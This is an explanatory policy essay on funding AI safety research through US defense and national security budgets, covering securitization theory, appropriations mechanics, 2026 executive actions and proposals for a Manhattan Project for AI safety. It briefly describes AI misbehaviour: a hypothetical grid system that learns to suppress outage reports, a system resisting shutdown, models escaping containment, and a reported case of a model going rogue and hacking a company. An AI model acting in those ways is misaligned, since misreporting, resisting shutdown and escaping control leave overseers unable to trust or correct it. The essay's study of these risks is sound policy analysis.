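# Funding AI Safety as National Security: Defense-Scale Budgets and Their Hazards

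## What it means to treat AI risk as a national security problem

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether through accidents, misuse, or loss of human control. Some people who think the world spends far too little on it propose that governments treat AI risk as they treat hostile armies or nuclear weapons, and fund the research through defense departments, military research agencies, or a new Manhattan Project. National security framing means presenting AI risk as a threat to a state's security, and therefore as the responsibility of its security institutions.

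Treating AI risk as a national security problem is attractive because defense budgets are so large. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the military for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A billion-dollar research program would be about 0.1 percent of that. Defense funding also has effects that are harder to see, and political scientists developed a theory about them decades before the AI debate.

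### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization is the process by which an audience accepts that an issue is an existential threat and so permits exceptional measures. Ole Wæver, a researcher at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, developed the idea in a 1989 working paper, borrowing the concept of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is an utterance that changes a situation instead of describing it, such as "I do" at a wedding. Wæver thought that a state's leaders perform a speech act when they call a problem a "security" issue, because they move it into a category where the state claims a right to use whatever means it needs.

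Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) turned this into a full theory, and Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* set out its usual sequence, which has four elements. An actor, perhaps a political leader, a ministry or a pressure group, claims that something's survival is in danger. The theory calls this thing the referent object, and traditionally it is the state. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. Only acceptance makes exceptional measures possible, such as secrecy or fewer limits on the executive.

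The 1998 book was rather vague about the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a later survey of the field, distinguishes two things an audience can give, moral support and a formal mandate such as a vote in the legislature. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked British public support for invading Iraq but had Parliament's agreement, and Britain went to war. For anyone who wants a research budget, the formal mandate matters more, because public worry alone doesn't fund a laboratory and Congress can pay for research even if most voters have never thought about it.

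*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that to say someone has securitized an issue is to say that they persuaded people of a threat, whether or not the threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, but Hussein had none. Warnings of a grave danger can also fail to persuade anyone. Calling warnings about AI "securitization" therefore doesn't debunk them, and a large appropriation for AI safety would be evidence that Congress was persuaded, but not of how large the risk is.

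The founders of securitization theory mostly regarded securitization as bad because it narrows the room for political argument. They preferred "desecuritization", the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining. Scholars in this tradition are therefore likely to notice the drawbacks of a security framing before its benefits.

Official language about AI also varies more than the four-part scheme suggests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts from government, technical organizations and the press, and found two ways of talking about AI. One names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action. The other treats AI as a source of diffuse future harm and calls for precaution and regulation. In the report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, passages on militarization made up 10.67% of all the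 coded material and passages on regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the proportions were 1.60% and 20.32%. These are counts of themes in two documents with different purposes, so they show tone but reveal little about either document's effects. They do suggest that the kind of danger a document emphasizes depends a good deal on which institution wrote it.

### One claim, with the nation protected and then humanity

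Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, presented a Senate subcommittee with a version of the claim that AI companies will soon hand AI research over to AI systems and then lose the ability to understand or stop what those systems do. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research nonprofit, guessed that there was a 50% chance companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. He warned that people would then depend on AI-generated explanations of what was going on.

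In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the claim on behalf of the nation, listing loss of control beside rival states and terrorists as one of three threats to national security. They are the actors (an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company), the state is the referent object, and the audience is the part of government that makes security policy. They propose measures modeled on those of the nuclear age. States would deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage the project, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They would keep advanced chips and the weights of powerful models (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) away from terrorists, make their own chips, and put AI into their armed forces.

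The claim that AI is a security threat can also be made on behalf of all humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The actors here are mainly scientists, and they are attempting macrosecuritization, which is securitization where the referent object, the thing to be protected, is humanity as a whole. The audience has to include the governments of all the major powers, and the measures change too. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, called for technical research together with an international governance regime. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020), a framework for threats to human survival in general, includes mutual restraint and resilience among the means of protection.

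The two versions differ in how they treat a country's own laboratories. If the aim is to protect the nation, an American lead in AI is part of the protection, and a rule that slows American developers weakens it. If the aim is to protect humanity, an American project is as much a source of danger as a Chinese one, because it makes no difference whose system escapes. The versions also differ on alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A government protecting the nation might reasonably treat this research as an asset to keep to itself, while one protecting humanity should want its rival to have the results, since the rival's accident could kill everyone.

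Hendrycks and colleagues do not fit the first version perfectly. They accept that one state's loss of control over its AI endangers all states, and they want restraint. But they expect the threat of sabotage to produce that restraint, whereas the scientists' statements call for agreement among states.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the two versions often point the same way. A government that fears AI-assisted bioweapons may require its own developers to build in safeguards, which makes people everywhere safer. If Washington makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, it also keeps those weights from terrorists. States first gave up biological weapons programs for national security reasons, then negotiated a treaty. In their view, the outcome depends less on who is being protected than on which danger a government fears and how it responds, and problems arise when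 its main aim is to beat a rival. That seems right for terrorism, where most governments want the same thing. It is less reassuring for loss of control, because the most obvious precaution is to slow down, and a government that fears its rival will be reluctant to do so.

People who care about humanity most likely make the national argument because it has a ready audience. Congress votes money for the defense of the United States every year, but no world parliament exists to fund the survival of the species. Buzan and Wæver observed in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) that claims above the level of states have trouble finding an audience, and Sears later blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of past attempts at macrosecuritization.

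### Safety, security and alignment

English has two words where Chinese has one, *ānquán*. As the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains, safety means the prevention of harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary. People speak of aviation safety when they worry about engines and of airport security when they worry about hijackers. (The occasion for the piece was Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.)

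Suppose an AI system helps to run an electricity grid. If foreign agents tamper with it or steal it, that is a failure of AI security, which is protection against adversaries who attack, steal or misuse AI systems. If the system misreads a sensor and blacks out a city without being attacked, that is a safety failure. If its operators trained it to keep the number of reported outages low and it learns to suppress the reports, that is an alignment failure, because the system effectively pursues a goal that no one intended. Alignment is thus a part of safety, and protecting the system from adversaries does not ensure it. The Center for AI Policy compares worrying only about misuse to worrying only about an airplane's pilot and ignoring the condition of the plane.

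The line between malicious use and loss of control is not always clear. Defending against a system that resists being shut down may look a lot like defending against an intruder, even though there is no human enemy behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce "AI security" as technical measures against malicious use, then cover loss of control under the same heading. A budget line for AI security could therefore fund a great deal of alignment research or none, depending on who defines the term.

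### Who could pay, and how Congress pays them

Four American bodies come up again and again in proposals of this kind. They differ in mission, and Congress funds them through different bills.

| Body | What it does | Annual spending bill |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Runs the armed forces and pays for research at military laboratories, companies and universities | Defense |
| DARPA (Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency) | Part of the Defense Department; its program managers, who serve for a few years, choose a hard problem and pay outside teams to work on it | Defense |
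| Energy Department and its national laboratories | Carries out research in physics, energy and computing, and looks after the country's nuclear weapons | Energy and water |
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | A civilian institute in the Commerce Department that develops measurements, tests and largely voluntary standards, including for AI | Commerce, justice and science |

NIST is not funded through the defense bill, so an advocate who wins over the senators in charge of that bill has not yet secured any money for NIST. Even the nuclear weapons programs get their money from another bill, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's statement notes.

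Congress also authorizes programs and funds them in separate steps. Authorization permits a program to exist, usually with terms attached, and appropriation grants it money. For the military, permission comes from the annual National Defense Authorization Act and most of the money from the defense appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the 2027 appropriations act, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), provides money account by account "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated." A safety program that appears only in the authorization act has permission but no funding. In the language of securitization theory, its supporters need two formal mandates, each written by a different committee.

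Neither act is certain to pass on time. When Congress returned after the November 2026 elections, it had not finished either act for the fiscal year already under way, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and the risk had grown that the Pentagon would spend the whole year on a continuing resolution. A continuing resolution is a stopgap that broadly extends the previous year's funding and normally forbids new programs.

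The administration wanted $350 billion for defense through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by simple majority. The request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". The AI item shows how large a request can become in a defense budget, but it is for infrastructure and guarantees no money for safety research. One-time money also suits buildings better than research groups, which need salaries every year.

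The authorization act can set policy as well as authorize spending. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to use the 2027 act to limit AI chip sales to China. Lawmakers could add a safety measure in the same way, alongside measures meant to hold back a rival.

### The bargain

Advocates of the national security framing propose accepting the habits of security institutions in return for larger AI safety budgets. Theory gives some reason to expect the larger budgets. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that stories of existential risk from AI mobilize political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. Regulatory resources are different from research grants, however, and it would take evidence to show whether the effect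 reaches laboratory budgets.

The habits are better documented. Security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in a program, as *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, reports that critics associate treating non-military threats as security issues with secrecy and the growth of executive power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a further problem specific to AI. Once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices that had several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival, and the case against regulation becomes very hard to resist. Major AI companies have adopted the same language in their submissions to the government. People who want fewer precautions can therefore use the security framing just as easily as people who want more, and some of them have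 far more lobbyists.

Not every safety policy needs a national security justification. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a duty to report large training runs and test results, like the one in the 2023 executive order, is standard practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where no one has to claim that the state's survival is at stake. AI also had wide public attention by late 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and describes proposals for mandatory kill switches and bans on superintelligence. But while companies bear most of the cost of complying with a rule, the Treasury would have to pay for defense-scale research every year, which is why a national security justification looks tempting for that research.

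## How the security framing can raise budgets, and what it has bought so far

Suppose a senator believes that AI systems could escape human control and wants the Pentagon to spend $200 million a year on research to prevent it. Before the money reaches any researchers, enough people in power have to accept the claim, the president or Congress has to give an agency the job, Congress has to appropriate the money, and agency officials have to sign contracts. Different people make each decision, and the program can fail at any step.

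### From a warning to a signed contract

In September 2026 President Trump called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, and said that the justice system already acted as a safeguard. In the same post he announced an "AI Force". In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it and named it the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton calls superintelligence a "national security issue", as WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports, but he opposes a pause because other countries are still developing the technology. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying "the risk of not being first is high."

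So Clayton accepts that AI is a matter of national security, but the threat he has in mind is another country getting ahead. That is a good reason to fund data centers but not alignment research. An advocate who persuades a government that AI is a security issue still has to persuade it that loss of control is the danger.

Some members of Congress support the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, a small office within NIST that tests advanced AI models. The week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Jay Obernolte told a hearing that the incident underscored the urgency of CAISI's work. The House science committee had already approved his bill to establish CAISI in law, with no votes against. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the hearing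 that CAISI could use more resources. Yet FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year, but appropriators would still have to provide the money in the commerce, justice and science bill, where the White House wants to spend less. Its fiscal 2027 proposal would cut NIST's budget by $993 million, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*. Congress has largely ignored earlier proposals to cut NIST, so this one may fail as well. CAISI's budget has not changed, even though it has support from both parties and the president's own science adviser.

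A president can issue an executive order without Congress, but the order can only direct how agencies use money they already have. Trump's order of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", includes the standard condition that it takes effect "subject to the availability of appropriations" (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). An agency that starts a safety program because of an order has to take the money from something else or relabel existing work.

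This order is almost entirely about names. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and it defines the new term to cover the same technologies that the law already called AI. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a government document that never mentions AI may now be using the new term instead. Anyone who adds up federal AI spending across 2026 and 2027 will have to search for both terms.

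It can be hard to tell whether money is new even when the label stays the same. For Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system, the administration requested $400 million in regular appropriations and about $17 billion through reconciliation. Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion in regular appropriations, according to MeriTalk. That figure can truthfully be presented as a large increase, at more than twenty times the regular request, or as a large cut, at a little over half of the total request.

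Defense plans can also end up underfunded when they depend on two laws. For fiscal 2026, the administration expected reconciliation to pay for part of its defense plans, but the law Congress passed did not match the budget request. The Senate Appropriations Committee reported that the Pentagon identified $26.6 billion in shortfalls as a result.

After Congress appropriates money, an agency still has to "obligate" it, or legally commit it, usually by signing a contract. The Pentagon had obligated only half of its reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress provided them, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Much of that money was for things the Pentagon already buys. The senator's safety program would first need a manager, a list of research problems and a competition between bidders, so it would probably be no quicker.

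### Why defense bills can pay more

The main attraction of the defense channel is that Congress has passed the annual defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, while many other bills have failed. When Trump vetoed the act for fiscal 2021, Congress overrode him. Legal 500 expects the 2027 act to pass despite a bitter dispute over its size, and expects lawmakers to attach technology and national security measures that can't pass on their own.

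If the authorizing and appropriating committees both want something, they can also give the Pentagon more than it asked for. The Congressional Research Service reports that this happened with warships in fiscal 2026. The Navy planned to pay for additional destroyers and a second submarine through reconciliation, but the committees disliked the plan, and Congress authorized and appropriated more regular money than the Navy had requested. Alignment research, however, has no constituency comparable to the thousands of shipyard workers and their senators who care about destroyers.

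Bipartisan support also has limits. Late in 2026, Senate Democrats' objections to the overall level of defense spending and to the conflict with Iran held up both defense acts. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the two acts together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress fails to do so, the Pentagon could spend the full year under a continuing resolution, as it first did in fiscal 2025. Continuing resolutions usually bar new programs. Congress can make exceptions, but the ones the White House has requested are for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome.

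A larger defense budget doesn't raise funding for every kind of research either. Alignment research would mostly count as what the Pentagon calls basic or applied research, the early stages before anyone builds a prototype. In the Pentagon's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the total request for research and development rises by 63%, from $210 billion in fiscal 2026 to $344 billion in fiscal 2027, but basic research falls by 11% to $2.1 billion and applied research by 23% to $6.1 billion. Prototypes and systems already in use account for most of the increase.

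A large defense budget doesn't guarantee money for AI science. In fiscal 2026, for example, the Army had three budget lines for early-stage AI and machine learning research, worth $68 million together. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested nothing for any of them, though the Army may have moved the work into other accounts.

Congress may also provide less for research and development than requested. The Senate appropriators' draft would add about $92 billion to the regular request for munitions, drones, missile defense and other priorities while leaving the overall sum almost unchanged, so it would have to cut other accounts. Research and development is one of them, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. The draft provides $203 billion for it, against a regular request of $219 billion. That is still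 far more than the $145 billion in regular money for fiscal 2026, but a new safety program would have to compete with munitions for funding.

### What "defense-scale" means in dollars

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI safety can have two very different sums in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) puts the total cost of the original at $24 billion in 2023 dollars. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, so this figure implies a roughly twelvefold rise in prices. Consumer prices have risen by more than that, and adjusting for them would put the total above $30 billion. Even the higher figure is about 3% of one year's defense appropriations.

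The other calculation uses the project's share of the economy. In its peak year, the project took about 0.4% of American output. Output in 1944 was roughly $220 billion, so the project spent about $0.9 billion that year, nearly half of its total cost. That is plausible, because most of the money went into building enormous factories quickly. The same share of a $30 trillion economy would be $120 billion a year. Senate appropriators put their $1.07 trillion bill at 3.22% of output, which implies that the economy is now about $33 trillion and raises the figure to $133 billion.

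Adjusting the peak year's $0.9 billion for prices instead, at the same twelvefold rate, gives about $11 billion. The two methods' results differ so much because the economy is about twelve times larger in real terms than it was in 1944. The price method estimates the cost of buying the same things again, while the share method measures how much of its income the country was willing to give up during a world war. The price method seems more sensible for a research program, since a larger economy doesn't by itself mean that the research takes more people or machines.

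The table compares these sums with CAISI's budget and one part of DARPA's. The DARPA figure comes from HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. The agency's total budget has been somewhat more than $4 billion a year.

| Sum | Dollars | Multiple of CAISI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 1 |
| CAISI under Obernolte's bill | $20 million | 2 |
| What Obernolte thinks CAISI will need each year | about $100 million | 10 |
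| DARPA's advanced technology line, fiscal 2026 request | $1.73 billion | 173 |
| DARPA as a whole, approximate | $4 billion | 400 |
| Manhattan Project's peak year, adjusted for prices | about $11 billion | 1,100 |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 request | $46 billion | 4,600 |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of output, applied today | $120–133 billion | 12,000–13,000 |

The largest of these is hard to take seriously as a research budget, because it would consume about two thirds of all the research and development money in the Senate's defense bill. The sixth figure in the table, $11 billion, is more than twice DARPA's total spending. A safety program a hundred times CAISI's present size would cost only $1 billion, so most realistic proposals are far too small to be called a Manhattan Project. The administration has, however, requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure,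 almost twice the Foundation for American Innovation's figure for the entire bomb project.

### What the framing has bought so far

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, mostly recommends ways to help American AI develop faster and spread more widely. It also recommends that DARPA lead a program on interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI model), control and robustness. A plan like this has no budget, so each agency has to pay for its share of the recommendations or persuade Congress to do so.

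An executive order in November 2025 created the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to build AI systems that speed up research. In it, the president compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Some people had wanted a Manhattan Project for AI safety, but this program's purpose is scientific discovery. The money has to come from the energy and water appropriations bill.

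The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, deals more directly with safety. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains, the promises are voluntary, and the accord says only that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". The companies will pay, so the accord could raise spending on safety without any public money. But many of them already had safety teams, and some of what they spend under the accord will be existing spending, relabeled.

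On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to build up America.gov, a website where people can find government services through an AI chatbot. This is a program for adopting AI, and Crowell & Moring expects it to bring new contracts as agencies connect their services to the site.

Trump modeled the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), but the two have little in common financially. Congress established the Space Force by law, and the Pentagon has requested $41 billion for Space Force research alone in fiscal 2027. The Super Intelligence Force is a committee of four officials with 120 days to write a report. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as a research laboratory. According to Cybernews, the group's charter is to find ways to strengthen the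 federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", which suggests it is not meant to create new programs. One of the four, Emil Michael, does have a large research budget, because he oversees research at the Pentagon.

| Measure | New money for safety research | New money for capability or adoption | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None in the plan | None in the plan | What agencies have since spent on its recommendations |
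| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | None in the order | None in the order | Later Energy Department spending, how much of it is new, and any share for safety |
| Renaming order, September 29, 2026 | None | None | Whether a new legal definition will change which programs qualify for funds |
| America.gov order, September 29, 2026 | None | Contracts likely | The total cost |
| White House Accord, September 29, 2026 | No public money; companies pay for controls and audits | None | How much the companies will spend beyond what they already did |
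| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None announced | None announced | What its report will recommend |
| Fiscal 2027 defense bills, not yet final | Unknown | $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones, through reconciliation | What Congress will enact |

The only large sums are in the last row, and they are requests. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that by the final weeks of the 2026 session, the reconciliation bill meant to provide them appeared to have reached a dead end. The chambers also had not agreed on totals for the regular spending bills, and government funding was due to run out on December 11. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their own bill, including money for autonomous systems, so part of the capability spending may survive even if reconciliation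 fails.

The fiscal 2026 spending package gives a better idea of what Congress enacts. Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* describes two AI items in the defense portion. One adds $40 million for technology cooperation with Britain and Australia, which covers AI among other fields, and the other encourages military laboratories to help train a workforce. Elsewhere in the package, Congress told agencies to report on fraud detection, AI-generated robocalls and the use of AI against money laundering. These requests are sensible, but none funds research into loss of control.

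It may be too early to expect more. The most alarming incidents and warnings came in the summer and autumn of 2026, and the budget process is slow. The Super Intelligence Force should finish its report around the beginning of February 2027, about when the president is due to send Congress a budget for fiscal 2028. If the report led to a research program, and Congress funded it on time and at the first attempt, the money would arrive in October 2027. If the agency then took a year to commit half of it, as the Pentagon did with its reconciliation funds, much of the work would start in late 2028. Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that companies would have fully automated AI research by then.

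So far, the security framing has produced much official attention to AI and very large requests for infrastructure and weapons. CAISI's is the one public budget for safety work that is easy to follow, and it has stayed at $10 million. This counts against the claim that the framing reliably raises safety budgets, though CAISI is a weak test of whether it raises safety funding through the defense bill, because CAISI's money doesn't come from that bill.

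### Could the field absorb ten times as much?

A tenfold rise would give CAISI $100 million a year. Obernolte proposed that figure in an amendment to his own bill, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, would have voted for it. Kratsios said at the hearing that hiring is difficult, because people who can test advanced AI models can easily earn more at private companies and few of them want a government job. He hoped to attract them for temporary "tours of duty" in government, and thought that this too would take money.

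Hiring would become the main problem at defense-scale budgets. If one researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing and support staff, then $10 million pays for 20 people, $100 million for 200 and $1 billion for 2,000. The Manhattan Project's peak annual budget, adjusted for inflation, would pay for 22,000, and 0.4% of today's GDP for about 266,000. The cost per researcher is a guess, and doubling it would halve these headcounts. CAISI could find another 180 people within a few years, especially if Congress let it pay them properly, but no one could quickly find tens of thousands who know enough about AI safety to do useful research.

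An agency can pay outside teams instead of hiring everyone itself, as DARPA does and as Britain's Alignment Project does with government-backed grants. This avoids civil service pay limits and brings in universities and small research groups that would never move to Washington, but experienced people are still scarce. A new research group needs someone who can tell a promising project from a hopeless one, and a sudden increase in grants would leave reviewers with many more applications to judge in the same amount of time.

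Money can be spent much faster on computers than on people. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out in 2023 that few researchers had unrestricted access to large models, and that fewer still had the computing power to test them thoroughly. To the extent that this is still true, existing researchers could put more money to good use immediately. But the foundation also described much interpretability work as labor-intensive, so extra computers would help some projects more than others. A government data center is also just as suitable for training more powerful models as for safety research, and an agency with more computing time than its safety researchers could use would be tempted to train them.

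Senate appropriators make a similar argument about munitions and shipbuilding. They say progress depends on steady, predictable increases rather than one-time infusions of cash, because companies won't expand a factory for an order that may never come again. A student deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate in AI safety faces a similar choice. A budget that doubled every year would reach ten times its starting level in a little over three years. Universities and research groups could plan for that growth if they believed Congress would keep paying afterwards.

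## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI safety

A Manhattan Project-style program is a large, centralized, government-run effort with a deadline, and it is usually secret. Several people have proposed one to make AI safe, and a commission that advises Congress has proposed one to build more powerful AI before China does. The most detailed safety plan is also one of the oldest.

### Hammond's plan

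In May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called in Politico for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, then explained the proposal in more detail in a blog post. Forecasters expected AI to match a typical college graduate on most tasks by 2026, and Hammond thought interagency meetings and public comment periods were too slow for that timeline.

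Hammond's project would have five functions. It would bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would build government data centers with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model couldn't escape onto the internet. It would require companies to collaborate on safety and alignment research, and to train and test risky models in these secure facilities. Academics would get places to study the inner workings of large models. The government would also get a cloud platform for training its own models on sensitive data, which Hammond saw as a hedge against corporate power.

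Hammond wanted officials from the Energy Department, or another civilian agency such as NIST, to oversee a joint venture that the companies would have to join. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project, but because a civilian agency would oversee Hammond's version, its funding would fall outside the defense bill, whose size makes the comparison attractive.

Hammond sorted AI research into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Green covered low-risk work with existing models, including nearly all commercial products, which companies could continue freely. Orange covered models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. Their developers would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model weights private. Red covered the most dangerous research, including the largest training runs, and companies could do it only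 in government data centers under official supervision. Computing power could serve as a rough guide to a project's tier, and the threshold would drop whenever someone found a more efficient way to train models. Companies have since gone far beyond GPT-4, so a boundary fixed in 2023 would now put the leading commercial models in at least the orange tier.

Hammond wanted the government to use its data centers to train models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some it had reason to think dangerous, to learn what they could do years before they reached the market. He put GPT-4's training cost at no more than $200 million, so $4 billion would have paid for a training run at least twenty times as expensive. He thought several billion dollars could push the known methods to their limit. Government researchers could also deliberately train models to misbehave, which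 he considered too risky for a private company.

This part of the plan is outdated. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that by March 2025 the resources going into AI equaled a dozen Manhattan Projects. A government that wanted to see new models years early would have to outspend the whole industry, and several billion dollars would no longer be enough. It could instead require companies to bring their largest models into a secure facility before release. That would depend more on legislation than on funding, but it would probably give the government months of warning rather than years.

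Hammond accepted that his project might produce a superintelligence by accident. He argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, either everyone will die anyway or the project will detect a model behaving dangerously and give governments good reason to shut everything down. The argument depends on his premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work, is coming whatever governments do. If governments could prevent or delay AGI, an official project to build it early would add to the danger.

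The project would also need a way to be shut down. According to an opinion piece at Common Dreams, American scientists justified their work on the bomb by the need to beat Nazi Germany, but carried on after the German threat had largely subsided. Hammond's project would have its own data centers, staff and contractors by the time there was a reason to close it, and he doesn't explain who would have the power to do so.

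### The case made to conservatives

Around the time of Trump's return to office, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, made a more political case in *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal. He argued that an AI nobody can control threatens American sovereignty just as much as a Chinese one does. In his view, a country that solves alignment first can keep its technological lead, while one that only wins the race to build AI ends up with a system it can't control. He cited the example of Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist who made officials think seriously about nuclear war.

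Rosenblatt wants the program to spend heavily on neglected and unconventional approaches to alignment, and to pursue many at once. He names no agency, budget or management structure, though he warns against "dispersed bureaucratic oversight". He also says that the best alignment research makes AI more capable, and ends by asking for a project that prioritizes capabilities and alignment together. This is politically shrewd because it asks conservatives to give up nothing, but an official could spend 95% of the money on capabilities and claim to have done what Rosenblatt asked.

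His view of China is also milder than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. He thinks China has not invested enough in computing to compete. He sees some evidence that Xi Jinping worries about losing control of AI, and he wants Trump to avoid pushing Beijing into a zero-sum race. If he's right, the United States has some time to get alignment right, and the case for a wartime deadline has to rest on how fast AI is improving, whoever builds it.

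### An Apollo project and a late start

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, instead wants an "Apollo project" for AI systems that people can control, combined with limits that would keep anyone from building AGI. He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. Systems that don't combine all three, which he calls Tool AI, could still transform medicine and science. An example would be a program that designs drugs brilliantly but can do nothing else.

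To keep developers away from the full combination, governments would track computing power, cap how much of it anyone may use to train or run a system, and impose strict liability for harm from systems that have all three properties. Aguirre thinks they could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. He also gives national security agencies a part, since their expertise could make the tools secure and therefore useful for defense. Much of what Hammond would do in a sealed data center, Aguirre would forbid everywhere. (The original Apollo program was public and civilian, but it was also a race against the Soviet Union, so borrowing its name gets rid of the secrecy more surely than the rivalry.)

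*Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which leading scientists accept the danger only when AGI is months or a few years away, and dozens of them then join a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The author does not claim that this is likely or desirable, but uses it to work out what the scientists would need on their first day, namely agreement on what the problem is and a rough roadmap for solving it. The author thought that neither existed, and doubted that even forty highly motivated, well-funded top scientists could solve alignment in a few years.

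One commenter suggested a way to give alignment researchers more time. Researchers would learn to read an advanced AI's beliefs, then check whether it expected a catastrophe if given internet access. If it did, governments would have more persuasive evidence than abstract arguments about rational agents, and might agree to security measures strict enough to give alignment researchers thirty years instead of five. The proposal assumes that researchers have already solved much of the interpretability problem.

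Starting safety work late would be risky even with a roadmap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that rivals would stay close behind even a project with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory. A team that put off its safety work until the project was nearly finished would therefore have very little time to do it.

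### The Commission's race to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the same name for a very different proposal. Its top recommendation of 32, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task." Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, and *Questions unasked and unanswered*, a commentary published the week of the recommendation, calls it well respected in Washington.

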